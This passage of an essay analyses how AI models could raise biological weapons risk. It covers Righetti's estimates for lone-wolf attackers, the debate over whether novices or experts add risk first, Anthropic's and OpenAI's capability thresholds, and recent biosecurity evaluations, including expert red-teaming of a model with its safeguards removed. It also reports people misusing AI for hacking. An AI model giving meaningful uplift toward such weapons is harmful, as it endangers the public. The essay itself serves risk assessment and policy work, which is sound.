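Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, has published the most detailed attempt to fill in the formula. He considers "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting on their own, who try to start an epidemic with a virus. He compares the present with a future in which AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning well enough to pass two tests. In one test, a laboratory trial, AI must enable an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

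The table shows his central estimates. The last row multiplies the others together, using the same chance of overcoming practical obstacles with and without AI.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
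| Attempts a year per million people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Successful attempts expected per century | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 3.4 | 0.05 → 1.0 |

Without AI, the PhDs account for about three-quarters of the expected successes. AI raises their chance of success in the laboratory by 20 percentage points, twice the graduates' increase. But the PhDs account for only 12% of the added risk, while the graduates account for about two-thirds. This is partly because Righetti expects AI to double the rate at which people without a PhD make an attempt. Without that doubling, the graduates' share would still be about 60%.

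This doesn't establish that graduates would add the most risk, because the scenario assumes their 10-point gain, which nobody has measured. The estimates are more useful for finding how large the graduates' gain would have to be to match the risk added by PhDs. If AI didn't change how often people make an attempt, a gain of about 3.8 points for graduates would add as much risk as a 20-point gain for PhDs. That is much higher than the 0.017 points in the simpler calculation, mainly because Righetti thinks PhDs are more likely to try and better at overcoming practical obstacles.

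A gain of 3.8 points is small, but a trial of about 600 people could detect a rise from 1% to 4.8%. That is roughly four times as many people as took part in the Active Site trial. The Active Site results are compatible with a gain of up to 7 points, so they don't show which group adds more. They do rule out a gain of 10 points, at least for the models and tasks tested.

Righetti assumes that one successful release in five would start an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, whoever made the virus. On these assumptions, the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The median estimate from the six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

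All these numbers are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the chance with AI is 0.15% to 13% a year. He had to estimate how often people would try from comparisons such as the rate of attempts to assassinate American presidents. Experts in a survey he draws on gave estimates of how often people would succeed in the laboratory that differed by several orders of magnitude.

The model leaves out some important attackers. It would exclude Aum Shinrikyo, which was too large to count as a lone wolf, and the historical anthrax case, because anthrax doesn't cause epidemics. Righetti chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI could make more difference to them. His estimates can compare graduates with PhDs when both act alone, but can't compare them with states or organised groups.

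People who intend harm also have to persist. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would continue for three months and 4% for two years. By the surveyed experts' figures, science graduates who keep going for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes in their group. To raise total expected successes much, AI would have to speed up the work enough for people who now give up after a few months to succeed before they quit.

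### Novices first or experts first

Some researchers think safety work should concentrate on novices because there are so many of them. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a forum post, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology is hard to use. It claims that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could, so most of the risk lies with attackers who don't work for a state. If the post is right, enough people already have the intent, and their low chance of success keeps the risk down.

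Brent and McKelvey (2025) support this position with a different argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warning that safety assessments may create false confidence by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person without formal training can sometimes do difficult technical work alone, but it doesn't show how many others would fail, and making an explosive is different from growing a virus.

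The case for novices is stronger in hacking, where far more people have a motive, such as money, and one person can attack many victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each used AI to attack many targets. Anthropic thinks such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. But the report doesn't establish what these attackers could have done without AI, and at least the spy was presumably already skilled.

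Other people would put experts first because experts can use a new model's abilities sooner. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so by the time a model can take a beginner through a whole project, it may have been helping trained people for years. A trial of experts would then give an earlier warning, while waiting for novices to succeed would mean adding safeguards too late. People who hold this view are often less worried about professors than about people with partial training who are stuck on one problem that a model may be able to solve.

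These positions mostly answer different questions, since one is about how much risk each group eventually adds and the other is about which group adds it first. Righetti's figures show how both could be right. When AI raises PhDs' chance of success by 20 points and graduates' by only 1, the PhDs add nearly four times as much risk. If the PhDs' gain stays at 20 points, the graduates add more risk once their own gain passes 3.8 points.

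The main disagreement is over how long the first stage lasts, and the answer probably differs between fields. In hacking it may be very short, because once an agent can do the whole job, a beginner can use it almost as soon as an expert can. Laboratory work still needs manual skill and judgement, so experts could have a longer lead there, but nobody can say how long without a trial of experts doing lab work.

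An early gain for experts also does not always mean an early rise in risk. If AI halves the time an expert takes to make a weapon they could already make, their chance of success may rise only a little. The added speed matters in the formula only if it stops the expert from giving up, being caught or running out of money. A trial of experts that measures only time saved would therefore give early warning of what models can do, but a poor estimate of added risk.

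Records of real use in biology contain little about novices. Anthropic's report describes five biological cases from 2026, in which every user was a working scientist, and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. These cases show that skilled people use the models for work that could be turned to harm. They don't show whether skilled people do so more than novices, because Anthropic was looking for state institutions and chose cases it found interesting. Anthropic also notes that users who openly state bad intent tend to be unsophisticated, while sophisticated users can make harmful work look legitimate.

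### Skill in the capability thresholds

Developers also have to decide whose gains matter when they write capability thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. Vaccaro and colleagues' account of Anthropic's commitment didn't mention skill, but this wording does. A model reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons.

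OpenAI's thresholds are similar. The table uses the 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What they could make |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Known weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Teams without world-leading specialists | Novel weapons |
| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Known threats |
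| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Highly dangerous novel threats |

A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can make a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment. The user's skill is then irrelevant. OpenAI's levels for hacking also mostly concern what the model can do by itself.

Both companies set a lower threshold for people with basic training making known weapons and an upper one for experts making novel weapons. In the formula's terms, the lower threshold covers a large group and the upper one a small group that might do more harm. Neither company's thresholds explicitly cover a biologist with a PhD who gets help with a known weapon. A model that helped PhDs a lot with known weapons but graduates hardly at all might cross neither threshold, although on Righetti's figures it would already have added risk. People who are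 most concerned about experts worry about this stage.

Small changes in a threshold's wording can change which skill level it covers. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to refer to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that made an ordinary team of experts much more capable, without replacing a leading specialist, seems to fit the old wording better than the new.

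The choice of skill level also determines which safeguards a company builds. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so it aimed its safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. Two of its five cases were about toxins, and the filter let most of that work through by design. Anthropic can no longer rule out that its recent models could meaningfully help skilled users. It now restricts a wider range of biological questions and wants to offer the most advanced abilities only to users it has vetted.

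### Where the newest models stand

Anthropic treats its most capable models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it has become less sure that they fall short of CB-2. It called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed Mythos 5.1 at the same level, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable, gives limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons.

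Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the company's tests of difficult biological and chemical planning. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 therefore saved more time than its predecessor, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so on this evidence it added little to the chance of success with a novel weapon. A team of specialists wrote the highest-rated plan, which is weak evidence that expertise still matters.

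Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2, but he doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden improvement in advance. He also complains that Anthropic never said what score would have changed its decision. That omission also affects risk estimates, because without a stated score, outsiders can't tell whether the company is waiting for a large gain among a few experts or a small gain among many.

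OpenAI has treated leading models as High in biology since July 2025, so its newer tests are more relevant to the Critical level. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge who was looking for ideas, and judged the model weak at creating novel threats. The test therefore paired a simulated beginner with a novel threat, a combination not included in the thresholds. It had only two testers, and a real beginner would be worse at recognising a good idea.

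In another test, GPT-6.2 Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without human help. This ability would make the user's skill irrelevant, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 forum post, proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model removes. It argues that companies already make important decisions between thresholds, since Anthropic introduced protective measures against novel weapons for Mythos 5 although the model had not reached CB-2. Sandberg and Nelson's model supports basing the levels on obstacles, because the number of steps and the hardest of them determine who can succeed. To set such levels for laboratory work, companies would need to know which steps stop graduates and which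 stop PhDs, and how far AI helps each group past them.
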